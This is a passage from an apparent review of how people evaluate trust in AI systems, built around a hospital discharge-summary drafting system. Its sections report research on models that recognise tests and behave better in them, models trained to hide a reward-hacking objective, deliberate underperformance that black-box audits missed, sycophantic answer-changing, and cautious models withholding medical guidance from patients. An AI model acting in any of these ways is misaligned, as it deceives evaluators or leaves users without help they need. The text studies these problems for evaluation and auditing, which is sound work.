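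Repeated runs are therefore worth the expense. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) ran each model 100 times on each of 90 prompts. Models with similar category scores could differ about tenfold in their expected number of failures at scale. The results also depended on what counted as a failure. A developer that counted only harmful answers would have missed that one model produced gibberish in 6.10% of its answers and that another, which almost never produced gibberish, failed to refuse in 14.14%.

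### When the version changes

A test result applies only to the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that an attempt to fix one fault can add another, with no upper limit on how much worse the new one could be. The only way they saw to regain confidence was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the change.

Language models are more concerning because retraining can change behaviour that has no obvious connection to the update's purpose. Between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 rates that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. An earlier update had made GPT-4o sycophantic. A hospital that had checked 300 summaries from the old version would know something about the new one, but it would have to guess how much, just as it had to guess how well another hospital's results applied to its own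 use.

It could reduce the work of retesting by keeping the 300 records, running the new version on them and first checking the drafts whose drug lists had changed. It would also need to retest after a change to the search step or the standing instructions.

### Trustworthiness benchmarks and their averages

Most buyers will never run their own tests, so they may look for a published score. DecodingTrust, a 2023 benchmark, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on toxicity, bias, privacy, robustness to misleading inputs and other measures. TrustLLM followed in 2024. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists TrustLLM's eight dimensions as truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. According to *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026), the TrustLLM benchmark scores only the first six. It leaves out transparency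 and accountability, which depend heavily on what a company discloses and who is responsible for mistakes.

Such benchmarks usually combine existing test sets. TruthfulQA, a common component, has 817 questions to which models tend to give fluent but false answers, according to *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026). *TrustLDM* (2026) is a benchmark for diffusion language models, which work on a whole passage at once instead of adding one token at a time. Its safety test uses harmful requests from two earlier collections, 50 of them from one. Its privacy test has 500 examples in which the model plays a database manager and users try to extract private information. In its fairness test, the model has to predict whether each of 200 people, balanced by gender, earns more than $50,000 a year.

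Each part tests something specific, but its label covers much more. A model could guess incomes fairly and still write vaguer summaries for patients who speak little English. By the rule of three, a model that handled all 50 harmful requests correctly could still have a failure rate of about 6%, and that estimate applies only to similar requests.

Combining the parts loses more information. *VMDT* (2025), a benchmark for video models, averages the results within each of five areas, converts them to a scale from 0 to 100 and then averages the five. These are its scores for four systems that generate video from text:

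| System | Safety | Hallucination | Fairness | Privacy | Robustness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luma | 83.3 | 67.6 | 57.3 | 65.1 | 77.2 | 70.1 |
| Nova Reel | 90.4 | 45.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 75.4 | 68.0 |
| Pika | 59.9 | 63.0 | 51.8 | 64.4 | 71.0 | 62.0 |
| Vchitect-2.0 | 67.4 | 49.0 | 62.2 | 65.8 | 64.0 | 61.7 |

Higher scores are better in every column, including hallucination. Nova Reel has the best safety score of the four and the worst hallucination score, but neither is apparent from its average. Pika and Vchitect-2.0 have almost the same average, but a customer worried mainly about invented content would prefer Pika, while Vchitect-2.0 would suit someone more concerned about harmful content.

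An average can also hide a change in a single model. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* tested the effects of pruning, which removes some of a model's parameters to make it cheaper to run. One method cut the fairness score of Gemma-1.1-7B, a small Google model, by a third, from 44.7 to 29.8, while the overall score fell only from 64.0 to 58.0. Another method raised fairness to 54.5 but lowered ethics, privacy and robustness, and the overall score fell to 61.4. In both cases, the overall score is the plain average of fairness, ethics, privacy and robustness, and excludes truthfulness and safety.

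Results for different contracts can't be averaged, because excellent privacy protection doesn't make up for an invented drug. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) made a similar point about ordinary software. No system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim of dependability has to state exactly which respects and conditions it covers. A hospital comparing suppliers should therefore ask for the separate results and look for those closest to its own contracts, although none of these benchmarks tests for invented drugs in discharge summaries.

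## Are outside tests enough, or must evaluators look inside the model?

A hospital that checks drafts against patients' records learns what the drafting system does, but not how. Some researchers think such tests are enough. Others think evaluators must also examine the model's internal workings, or at least find out how the developer trained it.

### Two sources of warranted trust

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two ways a person can come to have warranted trust in a model. Intrinsic trust comes from following the model's reasoning and finding that it fits the person's own idea of good reasoning. They compare this to trusting a doctor who cites respectable studies for her claims. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, as when patients trust a doctor because she has made correct diagnoses for years or graduated from a medical school with strict examinations.

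For intrinsic trust, a person has to understand the model's actual reasoning and know roughly what good reasoning would look like. A small decision tree for kidney disease is easy to follow because it reaches its answer through a few yes-or-no questions, but someone who knows nothing about the disease can't tell whether they are the right questions. Even a partial understanding would help, such as knowing that the model ignores something irrelevant like the number of commas in a patient's notes.

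Extrinsic trust depends on the quality of the tests behind it. Ideally, only a model that can maintain the contract would pass them. Cases from actual use are the most realistic evidence, but evaluators can't choose them. Evaluators can design a test set for a particular contract, such as equal accuracy for patients of different races, but it will resemble actual use less closely.

Nobody can follow how billions of parameters produce a discharge summary, so the hospital's trust will have to be mostly extrinsic. If the supplier made the system cite the note it took each dose from, a doctor could check the dose quickly but still wouldn't know how the system had chosen it.

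### Shen's ladder of access

Shen arranges people's access to a model in four levels. The last column applies them to the hospital.

| Level | Access | Questions it can answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unaware of the model | None | A patient who doesn't know that a model drafted her summary |
| 1 | Aware of it, but with little ability to run it | What do its inputs and outputs look like? | A hospital that has seen a demonstration |
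| 2 | Can run it at will | How does it perform on any task and any data? | A hospital that can put all its old records through the system |
| 3 | Can run it at will and see how it works | What has it learned, and how does it decide? | An engineer who has worked out how the model selects drugs |

Shen argues that level 2 is necessary and sufficient for evaluating trust, while interpretability, the ability to understand how a model works inside, is neither. This contradicts the common view, and NIST, the American standards agency, had written that nobody could determine whether an AI system was trustworthy without explainability. Shen points out that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that patients with new pacemakers check their pulse by hand until they come to trust the device.

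The argument that level 2 is sufficient has four steps:

1. To evaluate trust in a system is to judge how likely it is to fulfil a contract.
2. Whether it fulfils a contract depends only on how it performs the contract's tasks on the contract's data.
3. Anyone who can run the system at will can carry out any such task on any data.
4. Therefore, the ability to run the system at will is enough to evaluate trust in it.

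Interpretability isn't necessary, since it enters only at level 3. This conclusion follows, but mainly because step 2 excludes every requirement that doesn't concern behaviour. Shen also admits that evaluation at level 2 can take enormous effort.

To show that interpretability isn't sufficient, Shen imagines a person who can inspect a model but not run it. If the model and the contract were simple, she might be able to judge whether to trust it. A programmer can trust a short program after reading it, but she tests a long one. Doctors want trials of a drug however convincing its chemistry looks. Some programs even behave in ways nobody can predict without running them. Shen concludes that the ability to run a model is necessary "on many real problems", which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. The case Shen imagines is also rare, because people allowed to inspect a model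 can nearly always run it too.

### The uses and dangers of explanations

Shen sees some value in interpretability. Black-box tests require a clear contract and plenty of data, whereas someone who understands a model can predict some of its behaviour with little or no data. They can think of realistic cases that would confuse the model and try those first. They may also see that it is unfair before they can say which definition of fairness it violates. But Shen would rather people define the contract first and build a model to fulfil it than inspect a finished model to find a use for it.

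Interpretability is especially good at revealing faults. Suppose an engineer discovers that the drafting system always copies the drug list from the admission note. She knows it will be wrong for every patient whose drugs changed during the stay, even if the hospital's test records include hardly any such patients. Reassuring discoveries are weaker evidence. Even if the system used the latest drug chart, it could still misread a dose. Shen thinks even dozens of findings like this would not establish that a model will fulfil a contract.

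Explanations can also mislead. An explanation of a complex model usually simplifies it, so people have to decide whether to trust the explanation as well as the model. Shen cites an experiment in which people gave transparent models more independence than black boxes, even when the transparent models performed worse, and were less able to correct the transparent models' mistakes. In an older study, knowing why an automated system had made errors increased people's trust in it, even when it didn't deserve more. Expertise doesn't reliably prevent this. Jacovi and colleagues cite work by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists developed unwarranted trust in models whose mathematics they partly understood.

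These studies did not involve today's chatbots, which probably make the problem worse because they can produce a fluent explanation for any answer. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning. A doctor who trusts a draft because of such an explanation doesn't have intrinsic trust, since she has not followed the reasoning that produced the draft.

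### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues are mainly concerned with audits, which are structured evaluations that check a system against set requirements. They distinguish four kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of her choice | Test sets, and searches by trial and error for inputs that cause failures |
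| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each token | Searches guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | The parameters and internal activity, and the ability to train the model further | Calculating which inputs would cause failures, studying what the model represents, and checking whether more training brings out harmful abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results | Tracing faults to their origin, and testing what the developer did not |

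Their main argument is that black-box auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and have to guess which will be revealing, so they may miss unusual failures. With white-box access, auditors can calculate how a small change to an input would affect the output, and a computer can use this to search step by step for an input that causes a failure. Angell and colleagues' more efficient way of estimating rare failures also needs white-box access.

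Black-box auditors also see only the system as a whole. If a chatbot tells someone with a swollen calf to see a doctor, the auditors can't know whether the advice came from the model or from a filter that the company might later remove.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may adapt its answers to please liberal or conservative users. Black-box auditors can compare its answers to both groups, but only on the questions they think of. White-box auditors could train a classifier to detect a user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier failed, this would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to users' politics, although the classifier might just be a poor one. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that nobody has yet thoroughly analyzed a large model.

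The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Shen describes what evaluators could learn with unlimited runs, while Casper and colleagues ask what they can learn with limited time and money. When auditors look inside the model to calculate an input that should make it fail, they still have to run the model to confirm the failure. The result is an ordinary behaviour certificate that took less effort to obtain.

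Outside-the-box access makes a bigger difference. At Shen's level 2, the engineers who build a model know its design and training data. A hospital that pays to use a closed model may be able to run it just as freely without knowing either. It can't tell, for instance, whether the test questions were in the training data. Developers may object that auditors could leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work at the developer's offices or through an interface that keeps them from copying the parameters.

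### Black-box access as a minimum

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors need at least black-box access, which lets them run the finished model, but that this isn't always enough. Access to the training data, the training procedure, or the model's architecture without its parameters can't replace it, because none of these determines how the finished model behaves. The same data or procedure can produce models that differ in accuracy or fairness.

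Running a model doesn't reveal why its developer built it that way. Around 2017, one of Facebook's formulas for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes". In 2019, the company's data scientists found that posts that provoked angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the formula or abandon it.

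Cen and Alur decide how much more access an auditor needs by treating the audit as a statistical test. The test starts from a presumption, and whoever disputes it must provide evidence. Suppose the hospital presumes that the drafting system breaks the 1% limit on invented drugs, and the supplier shows it 200 summaries with no invented drugs. A system with an error rate of exactly 1% would have a 13% chance of producing these, so the supplier has not met the usual 5% standard. If the hospital instead presumes that the system is within the limit, a sceptical doctor has to prove otherwise, and the 200 summaries don't help her. The hospital could therefore reject or adopt the system on the same evidence, depending on its presumption. A supplier that can't provide more summaries would have to offer another kind of evidence, which may require giving the auditor more access.

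Cen and Alur also think that AI systems are better suited to black-box audits than people are. Managers who know that an auditor is checking their hiring for discrimination can hide their real preferences. An AI system's results, they write, are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how it would behave in practice. Research on evaluation awareness casts doubt on that guarantee.

### Models that recognise tests

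A model has evaluation awareness if it can distinguish a test from real use. If it also behaves better in tests, further testing may not reveal the problem. Suppose the drafting system invents a drug in 2% of real summaries, but recognises 60% of the hospital's tests and makes no such errors in those. The hospital will measure an error rate of

0.4 × 2% = 0.8%

and conclude that the system is within its limit. Another 10,000 tests would only make the hospital more confident in the wrong figure.

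Models seem to recognise many tests. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), frontier models can classify transcripts as tests or real use well above chance when asked. They rarely raise the subject themselves. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models with public parameters. In each model, a pattern of internal activity at the most informative layer distinguished test questions from real users' messages more than 70% of the time. Yet when GPT-5.4 read each model's answers to test questions, it found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of them.

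The questions that produced the most test-like internal activity did not reliably lead a model to mention a test. Evaluators who search a model's written reasoning for such remarks could therefore miss most cases. However, this activity doesn't prove that a model understands it is being tested, because test questions also differ from real messages in subject and style.

Training appears to make models mention tests more often. In Olmo3-32B, one of the six models, 0.9% of answers showed some sign of test awareness after the first stage of training, compared with 6.1% in the final version, which developers had trained to reason at length.

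It is less clear whether models act on this awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. It also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, in which adding or removing such thoughts had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that models' abilities to recognise a test and to act on that recognition vary independently. A model that is good at spotting tests may therefore behave no differently in them.

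Even so, Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

The danger of a model recognising a test is probably small for the hospital's contract on invented drugs. A model that invents a drug by mistake can't avoid the mistake merely by recognising the test, although it might take more care. Recognising a test matters more when the model could easily behave either way, such as when it can either flatter or contradict a user.

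### Searching for hidden behaviour

Evaluators might want to look inside a model if it could hide something from testers. Researchers study how well this works with auditing games, in which they plant a behaviour in a model and ask investigators who don't know what it is to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it, and trained it to conceal this. Three of four human teams discovered the objective. In another game, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

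Such games are hard to repeat, because people can play only once before they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as a bias towards self-promotion, in each of 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. With the best black-box tools, which used another model to write many varied prompts, it succeeded in 52% to 58%. White-box tools raised its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it on the groups with the strongest training against confession. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

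These results support Shen more than Casper and colleagues, but they have limitations. The agent often used its tools badly or followed false leads, and a human expert might get more out of the white-box tools. The best black-box tools also let the agent do things that a company may not allow in a finished product, such as writing the beginning of the model's answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also points out that tools that help find planted behaviours may not help find those that arise naturally.

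Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, ran a similar experiment with medical questions. They trained versions of a small model to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor then investigated 163 of these versions, starting from ten examples of biased answers. It found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three white-box tools helped it find the racial bias, but one made it worse at finding the age bias. Without those tools, it did best on models whose written reasoning often mentioned the patient's race, sex or age. The questions came from medical examinations, so the results may not carry over to real patients' records.

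### Where Shen's proof holds

Shen's proof assumes that evaluators can run the system on as many inputs as they need. This is realistic for the hospital's 1% limit, but not for very rare failures, because doctors could not check enough drafts. White-box methods are useful for finding such failures, even though Shen is right that they are unnecessary in principle.

The proof also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Evaluation awareness challenges this, but Shen's description of a model as a function suggests a solution. A function can respond differently to a test only if something in its input is different, such as a patient record that looks invented. If evaluators give the model exactly what it would receive in real use, the input contains no sign of a test. The hospital comes close to this when it runs old admissions through the system it plans to use. Evaluators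 of an agent can't come nearly as close, because the agent's input includes live websites and the results of its own actions.

Finally, the proof assumes that somebody has already written the contract. A doctor who suspects that a model recommends lower doses for Asian patients can test this with only black-box access, by changing the race in a set of records and comparing the doses. The auditor in Wang and colleagues' experiment had the harder task of working out which bias to look for. Understanding a model, or knowing what data its developer used, can help people think of contracts they would otherwise have missed.

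The hospital can therefore use its own tests to look for invented drugs, but it depends partly on people with more access to find faults it hasn't thought of. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used. If a supplier says that independent experts found no problems, the hospital should ask whether those experts could examine the model's parameters and training data or only use a chat window.

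## When does a single answer deserve reliance?

Suppose the drafting system passes the hospital's tests and invents a drug in only one summary in 200. A doctor opens a draft that lists warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause fatal bleeding. She knows the system rarely invents drugs, but not whether it invented this one. To judge this draft more accurately than the overall error rate allows, she needs a sign that separates good drafts from bad ones, such as a confidence figure, or a way to check where the warfarin entry came from.

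### Calibration

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of all the answers with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct, and the same should hold at every other level. If C is the confidence and Z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

P(Z = 1 | C = c) = c for every c

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Evaluators sort answers into bins by confidence and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight proportional to its number of answers:

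ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Suppose a system gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 with 60% confidence, of which 55 are right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, so the ECE is

0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125

Confidence figures can have a low ECE and still not be useful. This system is right 125 times out of 200. If it gave a confidence of 62.5% for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use the figures to decide which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out this problem. The ECE also depends on how evaluators choose the bins. For this reason, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, prefer the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. The example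 system scores 0.250, and the one that always gives 62.5% scores 0.234. A system that gave 70% for the first hundred answers and 55% for the second hundred would score 0.229.

The Brier score also rewards accuracy. A system that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence scores 0.09, while one that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence scores 0.24, although both are perfectly calibrated.

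### Asking for a confidence figure

The easiest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one, which requires only black-box access. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and requested a percentage confidence with every answer. Guessing at random among the four options with 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the models did worse than random guessing. The researchers conclude that Gemini, the most accurate model, was not the best calibrated, but the evidence for that is weak because its Brier score equals Claude's to three decimal places.

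Models tend to be overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that 11 models from 2025 or earlier gave an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, as people are. In one test, models guessed the age at which a person would die and gave the probability that the guess was within a set number of years, which the researchers could compare with official life tables. For guesses within one year, the average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability 9.6%. Models that reason at length before answering did much better on this test, with an average expected calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150 for the others. If the pattern carries over to discharge summaries, the drafting system's confidence will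 be least reliable for long, complicated stays, where the doctor most needs it.

One reason for the mismatch is that a confidence figure is generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn the phrases people use when they feel sure, but not how reliable those claims are. Better information may exist inside the model. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), one pattern of internal activity carries a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy, but the confidence the model states follows an almost unrelated one. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced the inflated figures in two models to a small set of components and improved calibration by adjusting them. Using the internal estimate or adjusting the components requires access to the model's internals, so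 a hospital would have to ask its supplier to do either.

### Token probabilities

A model also computes a probability for every token it might produce. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why the first stage of training, on existing text, pushes these probabilities towards calibration. If a model systematically gave too much probability to some outputs, rescaling the probabilities would improve its fit to the text, and training tends to make such improvements. Nothing keeps the probabilities calibrated in later training. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage, but less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for preferred answers.

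Even so, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that the spread of a model's token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than the confidence it states in words. Small models, with three to nine billion parameters, state nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

A token probability measures how likely a wording is. If a model divides its probability between "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen", it may look unsure which drug to list, even though both names refer to the same drug. Many suppliers also don't reveal token probabilities to customers.

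### Agreement across samples

Another way to gauge confidence is to run the same request several times and compare the meaning of the answers. If seven answers give a dose of 5 mg and three give 50 mg, the doctor should check the record. The method assumes that a model without the relevant knowledge will give conflicting answers, as it often does. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

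Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple version of this on 4,326 factual questions. Each of four leading models answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. By the scores they report, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of the questions to about 14%, while its correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. About a quarter of the answers it still gave were wrong, because a model can make the same mistake twice. In the hospital, an out-of-date drug chart could lead to the same wrong dose in all ten drafts.

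### Conformal prediction

None of these signals comes with a guarantee. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, adds one by producing a set of answers instead of a single answer. To apply it to doses, the hospital would take 99 old cases whose correct doses it knows. It would score how badly each correct dose fits the model's prediction, for example as one minus the probability the model gave that dose, and find the 90th smallest score. For a new patient, the system would list every dose whose score is no higher than that. The list would include the correct dose with at least 90% probability.

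This works because the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The method assumes only that the new patient comes from the same population as the old ones, in no special order. The model needn't be calibrated or even good, although a bad model will produce long lists.

However, the 90% is an average over patients. If one patient in ten has a long stay, the lists could include the correct dose for 95% of short-stay patients but only 45% of long-stay patients and still average 90%. The method therefore can't guarantee anything about the particular draft in front of the doctor. It is also hard to apply to a whole summary, since nobody can list every acceptable one. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 method that instead combines conformal prediction with abstention.

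### Why models state falsehoods

A doctor would need these signals less if the model left out claims it had no reliable basis for. Kalai and colleagues offer two explanations for why models include such claims.

The first concerns training on existing text. Suppose somebody mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones and asks which are which. Any language model can do this task after a fashion, by accepting the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of errors in what the model generates is at least

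2 × m − |V| / |E| − δ

where m is the share of statements it misclassifies, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements it could make, and δ measures how miscalibrated its probabilities are. For birthdays, the middle term is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. Nobody can deduce a birthday from a pattern, so m is large for birthdays that the training text didn't contain. Using the same idea as the Good–Turing estimate, they infer how many such facts there are from the number that appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least 20% wrong.

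The theorem allows for a model that states no falsehoods. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no errors. Its δ would have to be large, because it would no longer imitate the frequencies of ordinary text. Matching those frequencies is a different kind of calibration from the one a doctor cares about, and a model could stop doing it while still attaching accurate confidence figures to its answers. The theorem also fits a chatbot answering from memory better than the drafting system, which has the patient's dose in its input and is more likely to misread it than to misremember it.

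The second explanation is that later training and testing reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under such scoring, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. On the factual questions in the 2026 paper, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than its GPT-5-mini, but it answers over three quarters of them wrongly. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors by abstaining, so a developer who compared the two only on accuracy would choose the model that makes more errors.

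Benchmarks are probably not the only cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Developers also choose which scores to pursue, and most of Kalai's team worked at one of these developers, OpenAI.

### Making wrong answers cost something

Kalai and colleagues propose putting a confidence threshold t in the test's instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

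p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. Answering with an 85% chance of being right loses half a point on average, while answering with a 95% chance gains half a point. At t = 0, the rule reduces to ordinary accuracy.

School examinations have long penalized wrong answers. The new element is that the model is told the penalty and can adjust to it, which the 2026 paper calls an "open rubric". Having GPT-5 answer twice and abstain when its answers disagreed lowered its plain accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, but raised its score from 0.18 to 0.30 under a stated penalty of 1 point per wrong answer. The other three models also improved under that penalty. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the agreement check, so they would have done better by never answering.

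The experiment shows that the new scoring would give developers a reason to adopt methods that reduce false answers. But nobody trained a model under that scoring, so the experiment does not show that such training would reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely include a confidence threshold in their requests. The hospital could add one to the drafting system's standing instructions, and would then have to test whether the system followed it.

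A system that declines to answer too often can also lose its users' confidence. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, a research assistant that answers from a fixed collection of reports. When the collection held about 50 reports, the assistant declined 40% to 70% of requests, and users concluded that it wasn't much good. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 World Bank reports, the rate fell below 10%, and users began to take a refusal as a sign that the evidence was lacking. Users would probably also think poorly of a drafting system that left half the doses blank.

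### When a user objects

Doctors often test an answer they doubt by questioning the system. The reply is informative only if the system is more likely to keep a right answer than a wrong one. In a 2024 paper on sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues found that AI assistants of the time often abandoned correct answers when users challenged them. Training may encourage this, since human raters prefer answers that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes.

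An objection is evidence that an answer is wrong, but its strength depends on who objects. Suppose 80% of a system's answers are right, and a doctor objects to 90% of the wrong ones and 30% of the right ones. After she objects, the answer still has a 57% chance of being right, so the system should lower its confidence but keep its answer. If she objected to only 10% of the right answers, the chance would be 31%, and the system should defer to her. If the system always deferred, it would only repeat her opinion, and she might mistake that for confirmation.

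A system can also repeat a false answer when questioned. Two American lawyers filed court papers citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When others doubted that the cases existed, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and it answered that they were. Because either failure is possible, asking "Are you sure?" is a poor substitute for checking the source.

### Humility, access and recognition

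Karnatak and colleagues build such failures into their account of when a person has good grounds to rely on a particular output. They start from philosophical work on testimony, in which a trustworthy source is competent and responsive to the people who depend on it. From this they derive three conditions, each with its own parts:

- Epistemic humility means making the limits of the system's competence visible when the user is deciding whether to rely on it. The system has to explain what to do about a limitation, and keep signalling it when the user asks for confirmation, raises doubts or adds information.
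- Epistemic access means that the user can check an output in practice. She must be able to see whether a source supports the claim, find out why the system retrieved that source, and challenge or correct the result.
- Resistance to epistemic injustice means not discounting what people know because of who they are. The system has to give equal weight to the same evidence whatever a name or other detail suggests about a person's identity, and take seriously the needs of users without professional standing.

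In the hospital, a draft that acknowledges uncertainty might flag that the drug chart and the ward notes give different warfarin doses, and suggest asking the pharmacist. It would also need to link to both entries so that readers can check them. A link alone is not enough, because a system can cite a real document that doesn't support its claim, as some legal research tools have done.

One of their cases, IatroBench, helps explain the third condition, which is the least familiar. This 2026 benchmark by Gringras tests whether cautious models do harm by withholding medical help. In 22 of its scenarios, either a patient or a doctor asks about the same clinical problem. The five models compared gave the supposed doctor more complete guidance. In one example, a psychiatrist received detailed instructions for safely reducing a dose, while a patient with the same problem was only told to seek professional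 help. The scenarios described people who could not get such help or had already tried. A language model acting as judge found no harm from omission in 73% of the answers that a physician had rated harmful.

Karnatak and colleagues see this as a failure of recognition, because the models answered differently according to professional status when the clinical facts were the same. They think the other two conditions may have failed too, because the patient couldn't tell what the model had withheld or whether it was unable or unwilling to answer. A psychiatrist may be better able to use the instructions safely, and Karnatak and colleagues allow different treatment if the system makes it explicit and there is a good reason for it. But a generic referral neither discloses the different treatment nor gives a reason for it.

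Under the framework, all three conditions are necessary, and a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of another. But the framework is normative and has no validated instrument, so two evaluators could accept all three conditions and still disagree about how clear a warning has to be or how long a check may take. It is therefore more useful for finding which conditions a system lacks than for deciding whether the system meets them well enough.

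### The record of similar answers

The framework may also demand too much. The doctors in Shen's example, who trust electrocardiogram machines they don't understand, seem justified because such machines have a good record. Ferrario's reliabilist account can explain this, since it holds that a belief in a system's trustworthiness is justified if it comes from a reliable way of assessing the system. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi suggest that a doctor could assess a medical AI system by comparing its diagnoses with those he would have made without it. If such comparisons usually reveal how good the system is, his belief in it is justified, even if he cannot explain any of its answers.

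The process works only while the doctor keeps making good diagnoses of his own. This effort also benefits patients. Ferrario and Loi distinguish a doctor's trust in the system from a patient's trust in the doctor and system together, and the patient's trust depends partly on the doctor not trusting the system completely.

A reliabilist still has to say which record counts when the doctor looks at one draft. It could be the record of all drafts, of drafts for long stays, or of drafts for long stays in which repeated samples agreed on the drugs. Each narrower group resembles her case more closely but contains fewer examples. Suppose the hospital has checked 600 drafts without finding an invented drug, and only 30 of them belong to the narrowest group. By the rule of three, the error rate could be as high as 0.5% for drafts in general and 10% for drafts like hers. Karnatak and colleagues' condition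 of access matters most here, because the doctor can check the drug chart for the warfarin.

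## How is people's trust measured, and does it follow the system's quality?

The doctor's decision to check the warfarin against the drug chart depends partly on how much she trusts the draft. Researchers can measure her attitude by asking her, or her reliance by watching whether she signs without checking. To learn whether her trust follows the system's quality, they also need to know how good the drafts are and whether she would behave differently if they were better or worse. Few studies measure attitude, reliance and whether trust follows quality, so a finding about one is often weak evidence about the others.

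### How researchers build a trust questionnaire

Many studies use a questionnaire that Jian and colleagues published in 2000, often called Trust between People and Automation. Respondents rate how far they agree with a series of statements about a system. The questionnaire dates from long before people could confide in a chatbot. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Human-AI Trust Scale, which was intended to cover this kind of relationship too.

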